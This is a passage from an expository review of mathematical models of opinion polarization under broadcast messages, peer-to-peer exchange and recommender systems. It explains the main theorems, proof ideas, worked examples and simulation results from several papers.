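Hązła and colleagues apply the reinforcing user's update rule to a whole population. In each round everyone receives the same message v, such as an advertisement or a news event, and people don't influence each other. Since v and −v have the same effect on any one person, a campaign and its exact opposite both move supporters towards the campaign and opponents away from it. Reversing a person's opinion p changes the sign of every term in the rule, so two people with exactly opposite opinions remain opposite whatever messages the population receives.

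In one of the paper's examples, 500 people have opinions on three topics but none yet on a new product, which is the fourth coordinate. An advertiser repeatedly shows them a message that combines the product (0.75) with a position on the first topic (0.66). With η = 1, someone who starts at 0.5 on the first topic is about 5° from the message after five showings, and someone who starts at −0.5 is equally close to its opposite. Opinions on the product are now correlated with opinions on the first topic, though the two were unrelated before, a pattern political scientists call issue alignment.

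Theorem 3.1 assumes that each round brings a new message, independent of earlier ones and equally likely to point in any direction. The angle between any two people then almost surely tends to 0° or 180°.

The proof tracks that angle. A random message can widen or narrow it, but the expected change is exactly zero, so the angle is a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. A martingale that stays within a fixed range, here 0° to 180°, almost surely converges to some value. That value can't be strictly between 0° and 180°, because at any such angle the next few messages have a definite chance of changing it by a definite amount. The angle therefore almost surely converges to either 0° or 180°.

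The fair-game property also implies that if two people start 60° apart, the final angle between them must average 60° over all possible sequences of messages. The final angle is either 0° or 180°, so they end up opposed with probability 60/180, or one in three. In a population whose members start 30° apart on average, one pair in six ends up in opposite camps.

The camps never stop moving. Each new message moves everyone who isn't exactly in line with it or at right angles to it. Members of a tight camp move together, and the opposite camp stays opposite. With two coordinates and η = 0.1, a message typically turns each camp by about 2° in a random direction, which produces a typical net turn of about 60° over 1,000 messages. Who agrees with whom becomes permanent, but individuals have no fixed point, and in the long run an individual's position doesn't depend on where they started.

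Hązła and colleagues remark that convergence is quite fast, but its speed depends heavily on the step size η and the number of dimensions. For two people in the same camp who are already close, one can calculate how fast the gap between them typically shrinks in the long run. In two dimensions with η = 1, which the paper often uses in its examples, the gap halves about every 6 messages. With η = 0.1, halving takes about 300 messages. At that step size it takes about 15,000 messages in 20 dimensions and more than 300,000 in 100, because a random message in many dimensions has little affinity with anyone. With small step sizes and as many dimensions as real recommender systems use, the theorem may therefore describe a state that no real audience would reach.

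### Why the camps are about equal

If one person had started at −p instead of p, their opinion in every round would have been the exact opposite of what it was, and they would have ended up in the other camp. Everyone else's opinions would have stayed the same, since people don't influence each other. If the starting distribution is symmetric, so that each opinion is as common as its opposite, a person is equally likely to start at p or −p, and therefore equally likely to join either camp.

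Among 1,000 people, a camp then has 500 members on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The theorem also allows everyone to end up in a single camp, which counts as polarized in the papers discussed here. For 20 people, the probability of such a consensus is about one in 500,000, but only because the start is symmetric. If everyone starts within a few degrees of each other, consensus is likely.

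### Campaigns with a purpose

Random messages can stand for events that nobody plans. Hązła and colleagues also consider two rival influencers, each with one fixed message, and a coin toss in every round to decide whose message goes out. One might hope that competition would keep opinions spread out. But if the two messages are at an acute angle, almost every starting opinion ends up either in the wedge between them or in the wedge between their opposites. (If the angle is obtuse, replacing one message by its opposite makes it acute and changes nothing else.)

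When the angle between the messages is small enough, each wedge holds a single tight camp that moves back and forth inside it. The paper proves this if v·v′ > 1/√(2 + η), which for η = 0.1 means an angle below about 46°. The condition comes from contraction. A message always brings two people in its plane closer together if both are within that angle of it, but it can drive them apart if they are further away. Simulations suggest that tight camps form at every other angle except 90°, but there is no proof.

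A single influencer has more power if she can choose a new message each time. Suppose she wants as many people as possible to converge to some target opinion. Theorem 4.1 states that, whatever the target, she can get k people to converge to it if and only if some open hemisphere (half the sphere, without its edge) contains k of the initial opinions. She first repeats the message at the centre of that hemisphere, which everyone inside it likes, until their opinions form a tight cluster. She then moves the cluster to the target through intermediate messages.

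No strategy can do better, because none can win over a whole group that doesn't fit in a hemisphere. In such a group, the exact opposite of some member's opinion is a weighted sum, with positive weights, of the other members' opinions. If a strategy brought everyone in the group to the same point, it would also bring anyone holding that opposite opinion there. This is impossible, because opposite opinions always stay opposite.

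If opinions are spread evenly, every hemisphere contains about half of them, so even the best campaign does hardly better than repeating an arbitrary message. With either one, about half the population ends up at the opposite of the target.

Finding the fullest hemisphere is also computationally hard when there are many topics, though with a fixed number of topics, searching all the relevant hemispheres takes polynomial time. Even if some hemisphere contains 99% of the population, no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of people can always find one that contains 51%, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Finding one that contains 50% is trivial, because however the sphere is halved, one side holds at least half the people. The hardness limits how many people an influencer can win over, but it doesn't prevent polarization, since repeating one message also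 splits the population.

An advertiser can benefit from polarizing people even with a single message and an audience of two. Suppose that two people's opinions are 120° apart on existing topics, neither has an opinion on a new product, and η = 1. The message that most improves both people's opinions of the product narrows the angle to 98°. The message that most improves just one person's opinion of it widens the angle to 129°. An advertiser whose product needs strong commitment may do better with one convinced buyer than with two lukewarm ones, so it can polarize people as a side effect of trying to sell the product.

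### Strong and weak polarization

In *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021) study a wider class of update rules and distinguish three properties. One is polarization, which means that every two opinions in the population are either equal or opposite.

- Strong polarization: almost surely, the distance from the nearest polarized state tends to zero.
- Weak polarization: for any tolerance, the probability that the population is further than that from a polarized state tends to zero. It may still leave the tolerance again and again.
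- Weak polarization on average: for any tolerance, the expected share of rounds that the population spends within it tends to one.

The distinction matters, for example, when two rival messages are at exactly right angles. Each time a person is shown one message, the part of their opinion along that message is multiplied by 1 + η relative to the part along the other message. With two coordinates, a person's position therefore depends only on where they started and how many more times they have been shown one message than the other.

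Ann starts 30° from the first message and 60° from the second, and Ben starts 60° from the first and 30° from the second. When one message has been sent far more often than the other, both people are close to it and so to each other. But if a fair coin toss chooses each message, the two counts become equal infinitely often, and each time Ann and Ben are back where they started, 30° apart. With η = 0.1, the probability that they are more than 5° apart is about 61% after 1,000 messages and 7% after 100,000. This probability tends to zero, but the gap never closes permanently. Gaitonde and colleagues prove more generally that when messages are drawn at random from a set of mutually perpendicular ones, polarization is weak and, from almost every starting configuration, not strong.

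The camps also change members. Another user, Cat, starts 30° from the first message, on the side away from the second, so she mildly dislikes the second. When the first message leads, Cat and Ann are both close to it. When the second leads, Ann is close to it and Cat is close to its opposite. Late in the process, a poll would typically find two opposed camps, but a later poll might find different people in them.

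Strong polarization does hold for some other rules, including the signed model, in which people move by a full step η towards any message they like and away from any they dislike, however weak the feeling. In this model it holds in every dimension whenever the probability of each set of message directions is within a fixed factor of its probability under the uniform distribution.

The proof first shows that it is enough to find one positive number c such that the population polarizes with probability at least c from every starting point. As messages accumulate, the probability of eventual polarization, given everything that has happened so far, tends to 1 in runs that polarize and to 0 in runs that don't. This probability can never fall below c, so the runs that don't polarize have probability zero.

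To find c, consider two people less than 90° apart. In the signed model, a message can drive them apart only if one likes it and the other dislikes it. Any other message shifts both by the same amount in the same direction, and rescaling their vectors to length 1 then brings them closer. Dividing messages become rarer as the two people get closer, so there is a positive chance that no more ever arrive. This argument doesn't work for the original rule, under which a message can widen the gap between two people who both like it.

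Gaitonde and colleagues also add social influence. In their party model, each message divides the population into supporters and opponents, and people move towards those on their own side and away from those on the other. This model polarizes strongly if everyone influences everyone else, either directly or through a chain of intermediaries.

The fixed points here are invariant distributions, which are probability distributions over states of the whole population that one round leaves unchanged. If a small change in opinions always produces a small change in the response, the population weakly polarizes on average from every start exactly when every invariant distribution puts all its probability on polarized states. To prove this weakest form of polarization for such rules, it is therefore enough to rule out any other invariant distribution.

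### When people only hear each other

Outside messages help these proofs because they keep changing people's opinions. *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (Alidou, Baligács and colleagues, 2024) removes those messages. Instead, a random pair meets in each round, and one of the two reacts to the other's opinion as if it were a message. Once the population is polarized, it is at a fixed point, because everyone meets only their own opinion or its exact opposite, and neither changes anything. Under random broadcasts, the two camps keep moving.

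A population doesn't polarize if it starts as two groups whose opinions are at exact right angles. Members of different groups then have zero affinity and don't affect each other, so the groups stay at right angles. For "stable" responses, which vary continuously with affinity and have the same sign as it, the 2024 paper proves that any other start leads to polarization almost surely, but only if opinions have two dimensions or there are three people. For "active" responses, which never fall below some minimum strength, it proves polarization in any number of dimensions.

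In *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025) prove that the population almost surely polarizes under the original rule, in which the response is proportional to affinity. This holds for any number of people or dimensions, unless the starting opinions divide into groups exactly at right angles to each other.

The difficult states are those close to the obstacle. Call a state inactive if every two people are almost aligned, almost opposed, or almost at right angles. Each meeting then changes very little, because people nearly at right angles barely react to each other and people nearly aligned or opposed have almost no distance left to move. The people in such a state form tight clusters, with opposite opinions counted in the same cluster, and there are at most as many clusters as dimensions. A meeting between people from different clusters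 multiplies their tiny affinity by about 1 + η. With η = 0.1, two people need about 48 meetings with each other to get from an affinity of 0.001 to 0.1, and more if they start with a smaller affinity. Meetings within clusters can undo some of this progress.

In two dimensions, only one direction is at right angles to a cluster, and the other cluster lies along it. If two members of a cluster are 2° apart, at least one of them is at least 1° off a right angle to any given member of the other cluster. Any spread within a cluster therefore creates affinity between the clusters. In three or more dimensions, a cluster can spread in a direction at right angles to all the other clusters. The population can then become active because one cluster loosens, settle when it tightens again, and in principle repeat this forever with the same clusters.

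The 2025 proof tracks the logarithms of two quantities, the largest affinity between clusters and the largest spread within one. It shows that the population almost surely leaves the inactive state. With probability at least 0.7, it leaves because two clusters have developed a noticeable affinity while each cluster is still tight, and those two then have a real chance of merging. Since the number of clusters is limited, repeated mergers eventually leave only one, and the population is then polarized.

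Several questions remain open. The theorem gives no speed of convergence. It requires that any two people can meet, so it doesn't cover a sparse social network in which people hear only from their friends. It also assumes that people react as strongly to opinions they dislike as to those they like. The 2024 paper allows unequal reactions in its more limited cases, but nobody has proved how large the camps are then, because the coin-toss argument no longer works. Alidou and colleagues ran simulations with 100 people in four dimensions, with a reaction strength of 0.9 for liked opinions and 0.1 for disliked ones, and found that the two camps were still typically close to equal in size.

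### How much bias does it take?

In the geometric models any positive step size can produce polarization. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, reach a different conclusion with a model in which the strength of the bias matters. An opinion x is now a number between 0 and 1, and a person gives extra weight to evidence on their own side. For one person whose sources have an average position s, the rule is

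x(t+1) = (w x + xᵇ s) / (w + xᵇ s + (1 − x)ᵇ (1 − s)),

where every x on the right is x(t), w is the weight of the person's own opinion, and b is the bias. With b = 0, this is ordinary averaging. The authors base the bias on a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people with strong views became more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence.

Suppose the sources lean slightly towards 1, with s = 0.6. If b = 0.5, everyone who starts strictly between 0 and 1 settles at 0.69. If b = 2, there is an unstable fixed point at 0.4. People who start above it go to 1 and those who start below it go to 0, although they all see the same sources. Everyone stays where they start only if b = 1 and s = 0.5, because the two sides then cancel exactly.

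Dandekar and colleagues call a process polarizing if it increases the sum of squared differences in opinion between connected people, with each term weighted by the strength of the connection. They prove that averaging never increases this sum, however strongly people prefer the company of others like them (homophily). By this measure, homophily therefore can't polarize a population whose members average opinions without bias.

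To combine the two, they study two equally large groups with mirror-image opinions, one starting above ½ and the other equally far below it. Each person is h times as likely to be connected to a member of their own group as to a member of the other, with h > 1. The outcome depends on b:

- below 2/(h + 1), everyone converges to ½;
- between 2/(h + 1) and 1, the groups settle at two different opinions short of the extremes;
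- at 1 or above, one group goes to 1 and the other to 0.

With h = 3, the lower threshold is 0.5. At b = 0.6, the groups settle at about 0.88 and 0.12. They therefore move apart if they start at 0.6 and 0.4, but closer together if they start at 0.95 and 0.05.

This model differs from the geometric models mainly in that people discount content they disagree with but still move towards it, instead of moving away. A steady supply of purely opposing content would therefore eventually convert anybody who wasn't already at the extreme. Whether showing people the other side helps or harms depends on which response is closer to how people actually behave, which is an empirical question.

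### Three recommenders, one step ahead

Dandekar and colleagues also use the idea of bias to compare recommenders. Readers own red and blue books, and a reader's opinion x is the share of red ones. An unbiased reader is equally likely to accept a recommendation of either colour. A biased reader accepts a red book with probability x and a blue one with probability 1 − x. The recommender has data on who owns which books, but not on the books' colours. It takes random walks along the links between readers and the books they own. A three-step walk goes from a reader to one of their books, then to an owner of that book, and then to one of that owner's books.

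- SimpleSALSA recommends the book at the end of a single three-step walk.
- SimpleICF picks one of the reader's books at random, takes many two-step walks from it (to an owner and on to one of the owner's books), and recommends the book where most of them end.
- SimplePPR takes many three-step walks from the reader and recommends the book where most of them end.

Let x be the share of a reader's books that are red. A recommender counts as polarizing if the next book a mostly red reader accepts is red with probability above x, and the next book a mostly blue reader accepts is blue with probability above 1 − x. The table applies the paper's formulas to a reader whose books are 70% red, in a very large population whose red shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

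| Recommender | Next accepted book is red, unbiased reader | Next accepted book is red, biased reader |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSALSA | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleICF | 70% | 84% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% |

SimpleSALSA and SimpleICF polarize only biased readers, because they start from a random book in the reader's collection and so keep some of its variety. SimplePPR polarizes all readers, because it always recommends the book where its random walks end most often. If a small majority of a reader's books are red, it is certain to recommend a red one, much as a greedy recommender does.

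The analysis covers a single recommendation with a fixed record of ownership, so it gives the direction of the next change but not where a reader ends up. The authors leave the changing record to future work. The result is also weak evidence about an unbiased reader's taste, because such a reader likes red and blue books equally and would own more red ones only because the recommender offered nothing else.

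### When each user sees something different

The broadcast theorems require everyone to receive the same messages, but a personalized recommender sends different messages to different people. Hązła and colleagues list the targeting of subgroups among the variants they did not study. A small change to their random-message model reverses the result. If each person receives an independent sequence of random messages, each person's opinion still wanders over the whole sphere, with the same statistics as before. But the paths are now independent of one another, so the population ends up spread evenly over all directions, with no camps.

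The catalogue and the way the recommender assigns items to people also matter. One example is a population spread evenly around a circle, with a catalogue of two items at 0° and 90°.

| How the recommender chooses | Typical state after a long time |
|---|---|
| One coin toss per round for everyone | Two opposite camps, at one item and its opposite |
| A separate coin toss for each user | Four equal groups, at both items and both opposites |
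| Greedily for each user | Three groups: 37.5% at each item and 25% near 225° |

With coin tosses, people keep changing groups. Under the greedy recommender, everyone who likes at least one item locks on to the nearer one, which is the mode collapse described earlier. The remaining quarter dislike both items and never lock on to either, like the user in the earlier example. They gather around 225°, exactly opposite the midpoint between the two items, and form a group whose preferences no item in the catalogue matches.

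## Do creators who follow their audience make polarization unavoidable?

So far, the items have stayed the same, but creators on platforms such as YouTube or TikTok adjust their items to the viewers they get. Lin and colleagues add such creators to the reinforcing family of user models and prove that, under certain conditions, all users and creators end up at one position or at two opposite ones.

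### Both sides move

The model of Lin and colleagues has m users and n creators, each with a vector of length 1. In every round the recommender shows each user one creator, and user j sees creator i with probability p_ij. A common choice is the softmax rule

p_ij = e^(β u_j·v_i) / Σ_k e^(β u_j·v_k),

where u_j is the user's vector, v_i the creator's, and the sum runs over all creators. Kalimeris and colleagues' recommender follows the same rule, in which a larger β means less exploration.

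The user's vector then changes to

u_j + η_u f(v_i, u_j) v_i

and shrinks back to length 1. Here f is the general response introduced earlier, with the same sign as the affinity and, unless the affinity is exactly zero, a size between some fixed L_f > 0 and 1.

Creators react to the set J of users who saw them in that round. A creator's vector changes to

v_i + (η_c/|J|) Σ sign(u_j·v_i) u_j, summed over the users in J,

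and also shrinks back to length 1. Creators therefore move towards viewers who like them and away from viewers who don't, which makes sense if the platform pays them by average rating. A creator whom nobody saw stays put.

### Two users and two creators

Suppose tastes have two coordinates, f is the sign of the affinity, η_u = 0.1 and η_c = 0.05. Dan, a user, and Kim, a creator, are at 0°, while Eve, a user, and Lou, a creator, are at 80°. If the recommender always shows the closest creator, Dan sees Kim, Eve sees Lou, and nobody ever moves.

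Now suppose the platform guarantees each creator at least a 5% chance of reaching each user. Eventually Dan sees Lou. He likes Lou a little (their affinity is 0.17), so he moves 5.5° towards Lou. Lou's audience in that round is Dan and Eve, so Lou moves 1.4° towards Dan. When Dan goes back to watching Kim, he and Kim settle at about 1.9°, while Eve and Lou settle at about 79.1°. The gap between the pairs has narrowed from 80° to 77°.

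Each such crossing narrows the gap further, until all four are in the same place. By a rough calculation, the gap falls below 5° after about 600 rounds, or about 3,000 if the guarantee is 1% instead of 5%.

If Eve and Lou start at 100° instead, Dan dislikes Lou and moves 5.5° away, and Lou moves 1.4° away from Dan. The gap grows to about 103° and keeps growing until the two pairs are opposite each other. In both cases each user drifts about 40° on average, although neither would have moved without the guarantee.

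### The theorem and its conditions

Lin and colleagues call a state an R-consensus if all users and creators are within distance R of a single vector c, and an R-bi-polarization if each is within R of either c or −c.

Theorem 3.3 assumes that creators respond by the sign rule above, and that

- in every round, every creator has at least a fixed chance p₀ > 0 of reaching every user;
- users don't move too fast (η_u < ½);
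- creators move more slowly than users (η_c ≤ η_u L_f/2).

Under these conditions, for any R > 0 and almost every initial state, the population eventually reaches R-consensus or R-bi-polarization with probability 1. This holds in any number of dimensions.

As printed, the theorem allows η_c = 0, but creators then never move and so can't converge. The conference slides by Lin and colleagues include the missing condition η_c > 0. The word "almost" is also necessary, because two pairs at exactly 90° never affect each other.

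### The proof

A population that is close to polarized stays close to polarized. If everyone is near c or −c, a user near c likes the creators near c and moves towards them. The user dislikes the creators near −c and moves away from them, which also means moving towards c. The same reasoning applies to creators.

Proposition 3.2 states this for any R up to 1, but that range is too wide. At R = 1, a user can be 60° from c and a creator 60° from −c, which leaves only 60° between them. The user then likes the creator and moves out of the region. The claim is correct up to about R = 0.77, where both angles are 45°, and the theorem only needs small values of R.

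The harder part is showing that from almost any state, some finite sequence of recommendations leads close to polarization. With a single creator, as with a single fixed item, this happens automatically, and every user ends up at the creator or at the opposite point. With 100 users, η_u = 0.1 and sign responses, every user is within 0.1 of one of these points after at most 264 rounds, according to the paper's bound.

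The proof then adds creators one at a time. Suppose all users and all but one creator have already polarized. Replacing a vector with its opposite only changes signs in the update rules, so we can flip every vector near −c and treat the polarized users and creators as a single cluster. If nobody in the cluster likes the remaining creator, we flip that creator's vector too.

The recommender now uses one user to draw the remaining creator toward the cluster. It shows the creator to a user in the cluster who likes them until the two nearly meet, while everyone else keeps watching the cluster's own creators. It then uses the cluster's creators to bring the user back, and repeats the process. If creators move half as fast as users, each round removes about a third of the creator's remaining distance, measured as 1 minus the cosine, apart from a small error. The limits on the step sizes ensure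 that a user who likes a creator still likes them after both have moved.

The exposure guarantee makes this sequence possible. With m users, any particular set of recommendations for one round has a probability of at least p₀^m, so a sequence of T rounds has a probability of at least p₀^(mT). The probability that the population is still not polarized after K attempts is therefore at most (1 − p₀^(mT))^K, which tends to zero as K grows.

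The theorem implies that each person's position converges, because once everyone is within R of c or −c, they stay within R of that same point forever, and this holds for every R, however small. Under random broadcasts, the two camps keep moving instead. When creators follow their audience, the final axis depends on chance and can point in any direction. If something disturbed one user after the population had settled, everyone would regroup around a slightly different axis.

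### Why guaranteed exposure backfires

Platforms often add a little random traffic to personalized recommendations for exploration or diversity. Lin and colleagues cite Yahoo! and the video app Kuaishou as examples. If the random traffic includes every creator, it satisfies the theorem's exposure condition.

Without such a guarantee, several separate clusters can last forever, like Dan and Kim at 0° and Eve and Lou at 80°. With the guarantee, users occasionally cross from one cluster to another, and creators follow them. Unless the clusters are at exactly right angles, each crossing moves the clusters closer together or further apart, and this movement can stop only at consensus or bi-polarization. Broad exposure also gives creators more similar audiences over time, so they adapt in similar directions.

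A temporary guarantee may be harmless. Lin and colleagues note that if a platform promotes new creators only until they reach a certain number of users, the theorem's condition may no longer hold afterwards.

De Pasquale and colleagues view random exposure more favourably, using the one-line user model in which a preference lies between 0 and 1. Their recommender usually shows content from the user's own extreme, but with probability ε it shows an item drawn at random from the whole scale. With ε = 0.2, users who stay on their own side average 0.9 or 0.1 in the long run, instead of ending at 1 or 0. In simulations with 100 users over 30 rounds, more random content reduced both polarization and engagement. They also propose guaranteeing each group of items a minimum exposure in the ranking.

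The two papers disagree because their assumptions differ. In De Pasquale and colleagues' model, users move towards everything they see, and the content doesn't adapt. If Dan and Eve moved towards everything they saw, and Kim and Lou moved towards everyone who watched them, all four would end at the same point even if they started 100° apart. The opposed camps therefore come from users and creators moving away from what they dislike. The collapse to at most two positions requires creators to move as well as users. If Kim and Lou stayed at 0° and 80°, Dan would keep moving between them.

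### Showing only the closest few

Large platforms commonly filter out most items before ranking the rest. Lin and colleagues model this as top-k truncation, in which each user can see only the k creators closest to them. By Proposition 4.2, lasting states with ⌊n/k⌋ clusters (n/k rounded down) then exist. If each cluster contains at least k creators, its users never see creators from outside it, so each cluster behaves like a small population in consensus. The proposition doesn't show that the population will reach such a state from an arbitrary start.

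The simulations suggest that the system often comes close to polarization. Each of the 100 runs has 100 users and 50 creators, with random vectors in 10 dimensions, and lasts 1,000 rounds. Lin and colleagues measure the "tendency to polarization" by the average absolute affinity between creators, which is 1 if all creators are at one point or at two opposite points. Relevance is the average affinity between users and the creators they see, and feed diversity is the variance of what one user sees. For comparison, the last column gives the tendency to polarization for ⌊50/k⌋ equal clusters in random directions.

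| k (with β = 1) | Feed diversity | Relevance | Tendency to polarization | Equal random clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (no truncation) | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

At k = 1, creators are as spread out as randomly placed ones would be. But each user then sees only one kind of content, so content varies only between users.

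The feed diversity in the first row is less desirable than it looks. The values 0.42 and 0.76 are exactly what the softmax rule gives for two equal, opposite camps. In that state, 88% of what users see comes from their own camp, and the other 12% is content from the opposite camp that they dislike as strongly as the model allows.

A second set of simulations starts from user and creator vectors fitted to MovieLens 20M, a public dataset of film ratings. With 2,000 users, 2,000 creators, 16 dimensions and β = 1, the tendency to polarization falls from 1.00 without truncation to 0.90 at k = 1,000, 0.41 at k = 500 and 0.20 at k = 10. Random directions in 16 dimensions would also give about 0.20. As in Kalimeris and colleagues' simulations, the real data determine only the starting point.

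Other filters work less reliably. If the recommender leaves out creators whom the user dislikes, lasting states with d + 1 clusters exist in d dimensions. In the 10-dimensional simulations, however, this rule produced something close to consensus, with a tendency to polarization of 0.97 and an average distance of 0.13 between creators, probably because users never see content that would push them away, so most clusters merge. Showing only creators within 45° of the user reduced the tendency to 0.30, but a stricter limit of 30° raised it to 0.47.

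Lin and colleagues also tested a recommender that gives a bonus to creators who differ from those a user has recently seen. On the MovieLens data, a stronger bonus increased both the average distance between creators and the tendency to polarization. Both can rise because two equal, opposite camps have an average distance of about 1, compared with 0 for a consensus. A platform that tracked only average distance could therefore mistake polarization for diversity.

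Raising β also reduced polarization in the simulations, and the slides recommend it alongside truncation. But for any finite β, the softmax rule gives every creator some chance of being recommended. With β = 5 and 50 creators, that chance is at least about one in a million. Under the theorem's other conditions, raising β can therefore delay polarization for a very long time but, unlike truncation, can't prevent it.

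### Creators with no audience

Creators never quit in this model. When k = 1, so that each of 100 randomly placed users sees only the closest creator, on average at least six or seven of the 50 creators have no viewers in the first round. They stay where they are and still count towards creator diversity. On a real platform, many of them would probably quit.

In *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) study how competition for traffic affects creators' motivation to produce. They find that a policy based purely on relevance, with little exploration, increases user satisfaction in the short term but makes the platform's content less rich in the long term. Truncation may therefore keep creators' styles apart but reduce the number of people who create anything. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their model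 does not allow users or creators to join or leave.

### What remains open

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Lin and colleagues list this as an open question, and no later paper appears to have answered it. The proof is little help in estimating the rate. In the 10-dimensional simulations with β = 1, it guarantees only a 0.27% chance of any given user–creator pairing, and a probability of about 10⁻²⁵⁷ for a full round of 100 prescribed recommendations. Yet a three-dimensional simulation with β = 1 had polarized by round 200.

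The theorem also doesn't cover the original reinforcing user, whose response is proportional to affinity and so has no minimum strength. Lin and colleagues' main simulations use this response and set η_c equal to η_u, which violates the theorem's limit on creators' speed, but nearly all of the simulations still moved towards polarization. In 2025, Alidou, Baligács and Hązła replaced the minimum-strength assumption with a proportional response for people who hear only each other. A similar proof for users and creators would have to handle creators who respond to several people at once.

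Attachment to initial tastes could change the result altogether. In further simulations, Lin and colleagues fixed some of the users' coordinates to represent traits such as age, and the more they fixed, the less polarization they found. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* adds to their framework a permanent pull on both users and creators towards their initial opinions. Users in this model also move towards whatever they see, so Theorem 3.3 doesn't apply to them.

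That paper shows that a greedy recommender leads creators to form clusters, and it treats these clusters as the harm to avoid. Lin and colleagues instead count more clusters as an improvement, because the alternative they consider is two opposed camps or a single consensus.

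## What changes when users also influence one another?

In most of the models so far, people respond to content but not to each other. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* connects them by giving the anchored user friends. On each topic, user i holds an opinion between −1 and 1, which changes to

u_i(t+1) = λ_i u_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) [a_ii u_i(t) + Σ a_ij u_j(t) + b_i c(t)],

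where the sum runs over the user's friends j and c(t) is the position of the creator the user watches. The stubbornness λ_i sets the pull of the initial opinion. The weights in the square brackets, for memory (a_ii), friends (a_ij) and content (b_i), add up to 1. Creators follow a similar rule, with the average opinion of their audience in place of friends and content.

If every user watches the same creator forever, all users' opinions converge (Theorem 1 in the paper). This follows from the contraction theorem if all users and creators are at least slightly stubborn.

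The theorem also describes the influence of the social network and that of recommended content as complementary, meaning that more of one leaves less of the other. This is true simply because the weights add up to 1. The network's share includes a_ii, the user's own memory, so a friendless user who remembers more would count as more socially influenced. Whether friends hold a user back depends on what those friends think and watch.

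### Friends can break lock-in

According to the paper's lemma, a greedy recommender with fixed creators keeps showing each user the same creator if users have no friends. In that case, stubborn users move only part of the way to their creator. The fraction of the initial distance that remains is λ/(λ + (1 − λ)b), which is one half for λ = 0.2 and b = 0.25.

The lemma can fail when friends also influence the user. Suppose two creators are at 0 and 1, and a user starts at 0.45 with λ = 0.2 and weights of 0.5 for memory, 0.3 for friends and 0.2 for content. The user's friends all stay at 1. In the first round the recommender shows the creator at 0, but the friends outweigh the content and the user moves to 0.51. The creator at 1 is now nearer, so the recommender switches to that creator, and the user ends at 0.82.

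If the friends' weight had been added to memory instead, the same user would have ended at 0.25. With friends but no switch, the user would have ended at 0.55. The friends therefore directly account for a drift of 0.10, and the recommender's reaction adds another 0.27.

### Recommending for the neighbourhood

The paper proposes a recommender that averages the opinions of the user and everyone who can influence them through at most d links in the network, then looks for creators near that average. Setting d = 0 gives the greedy recommender, which looks for creators near the user's own opinion.

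The main simulation has 600 users, 50 creators and two topics. Users start at random positions, and each is influenced by 11 others on average, mostly people with similar opinions. The recommender offers the five creators closest to its target, and the user picks one at random, favouring the closer ones.

The paper sorts users into groups and scores clustering from −1 to 1 by comparing each user's distance from their own group with their distance from the nearest other group. With d = 0, users form distinct groups around creators. These groups fade with d = 6, but users see content much further from their opinions. The paper recommends d = 3, where clustering has dropped sharply and satisfaction (the closeness of content to the user's opinion) is still high. In tests that offered users only one to four creators, fewer choices produced more clusters, but d = 3 always produced fewer clusters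 than d = 0.

A recommender can reduce clustering and still cause more drift. In this simulation a typical link spans about a third of a unit in a square of side 2, so six links reach most of the way across, and for d = 6 the target is close to the population average for nearly everyone. A user with no friends, at 0.9 with λ = 0.2 and b = 0.25, moves half the distance to whatever they watch. A greedy recommender with a creator at 0.8 takes them to 0.85, while one that aims for an average of 0 takes them to 0.45. The second recommender would score better on clustering, although it causes nine times as much drift.

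Another run raised the average number of connections from 11 to 21 and produced less clustering, even under the greedy recommender. However, for a user with 21 connections, the smallest weights in the paper's stated ranges add up to 1.225, more than the required total of 1, so some weights must have been smaller than stated. If recommended content received less weight, that could explain part of the reduction in clustering.

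The paper also runs a test on a Facebook network of 4,039 people, with 120 simulated creators and three topics. Only the friendships are real. The paper splits the network into 34 communities and gives the members of each similar random initial opinions, so the test provides little evidence about how actual users respond.

### Content that is too far away

Every user in that model moves towards whatever they watch, however much they disagree with it. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, assume instead that people largely reject content far from their views. Their model is

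x(t+1) = aWx(t) + (1 − a)ψ(x(t), u).

Here x lists everyone's opinions, and W contains the weights that people give one another, with each row adding up to 1 and influence equally strong in both directions. The number a is the weight of social influence. For a user at x who sees content at u, the response is

ψ(x, u) = u e^(−α(u − x)²).

If u = x, the response is x, so the content itself causes no change. As the distance between u and x grows, the response shrinks towards zero, faster when the user's sensitivity α is large. Users are not continually drawn back to their initial opinions.

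Suppose that everyone sees the same content u, between 0 and 1, in every round. The response never changes by more than u√(2α/e) times the change in opinion, so one round multiplies the distance between two states of the population by at most a + (1 − a)u√(2α/e). This factor is below 1 exactly when

u < √(e/(2α)) ≈ 1.17/√α,

and then everyone converges to u from any start. For α = 4, the limit is 0.583.

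At a higher threshold, 0.7835 for α = 4, two more fixed points at which everyone agrees appear, one stable and one unstable. Rescaling the equation shows that this threshold is about 1.57/√α. The theorem assumes α > 2, but the threshold lies within the permitted range of u only if α is above about 2.46. Between the two thresholds, u is the only fixed point at which everyone agrees, but there is no proof that everyone reaches it.

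The extra fixed points appear even with a single user. For example, with α = 4 and a = 0.5, the update is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5ψ(x(t), u).

| Content u | Fixed points | Where a user who starts at 0 ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.14, 0.33 (unstable), 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.05, 0.55 (unstable), 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.02, 0.70 (unstable), 1.00 | 0.02 |

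Content at 0.7 eventually convinces a neutral user completely, while content at 0.8 hardly moves them. A user has to start above 0.55 to end at 0.9. Grünter and colleagues conclude that sending everyone a strong message can achieve less than sending a mild one.

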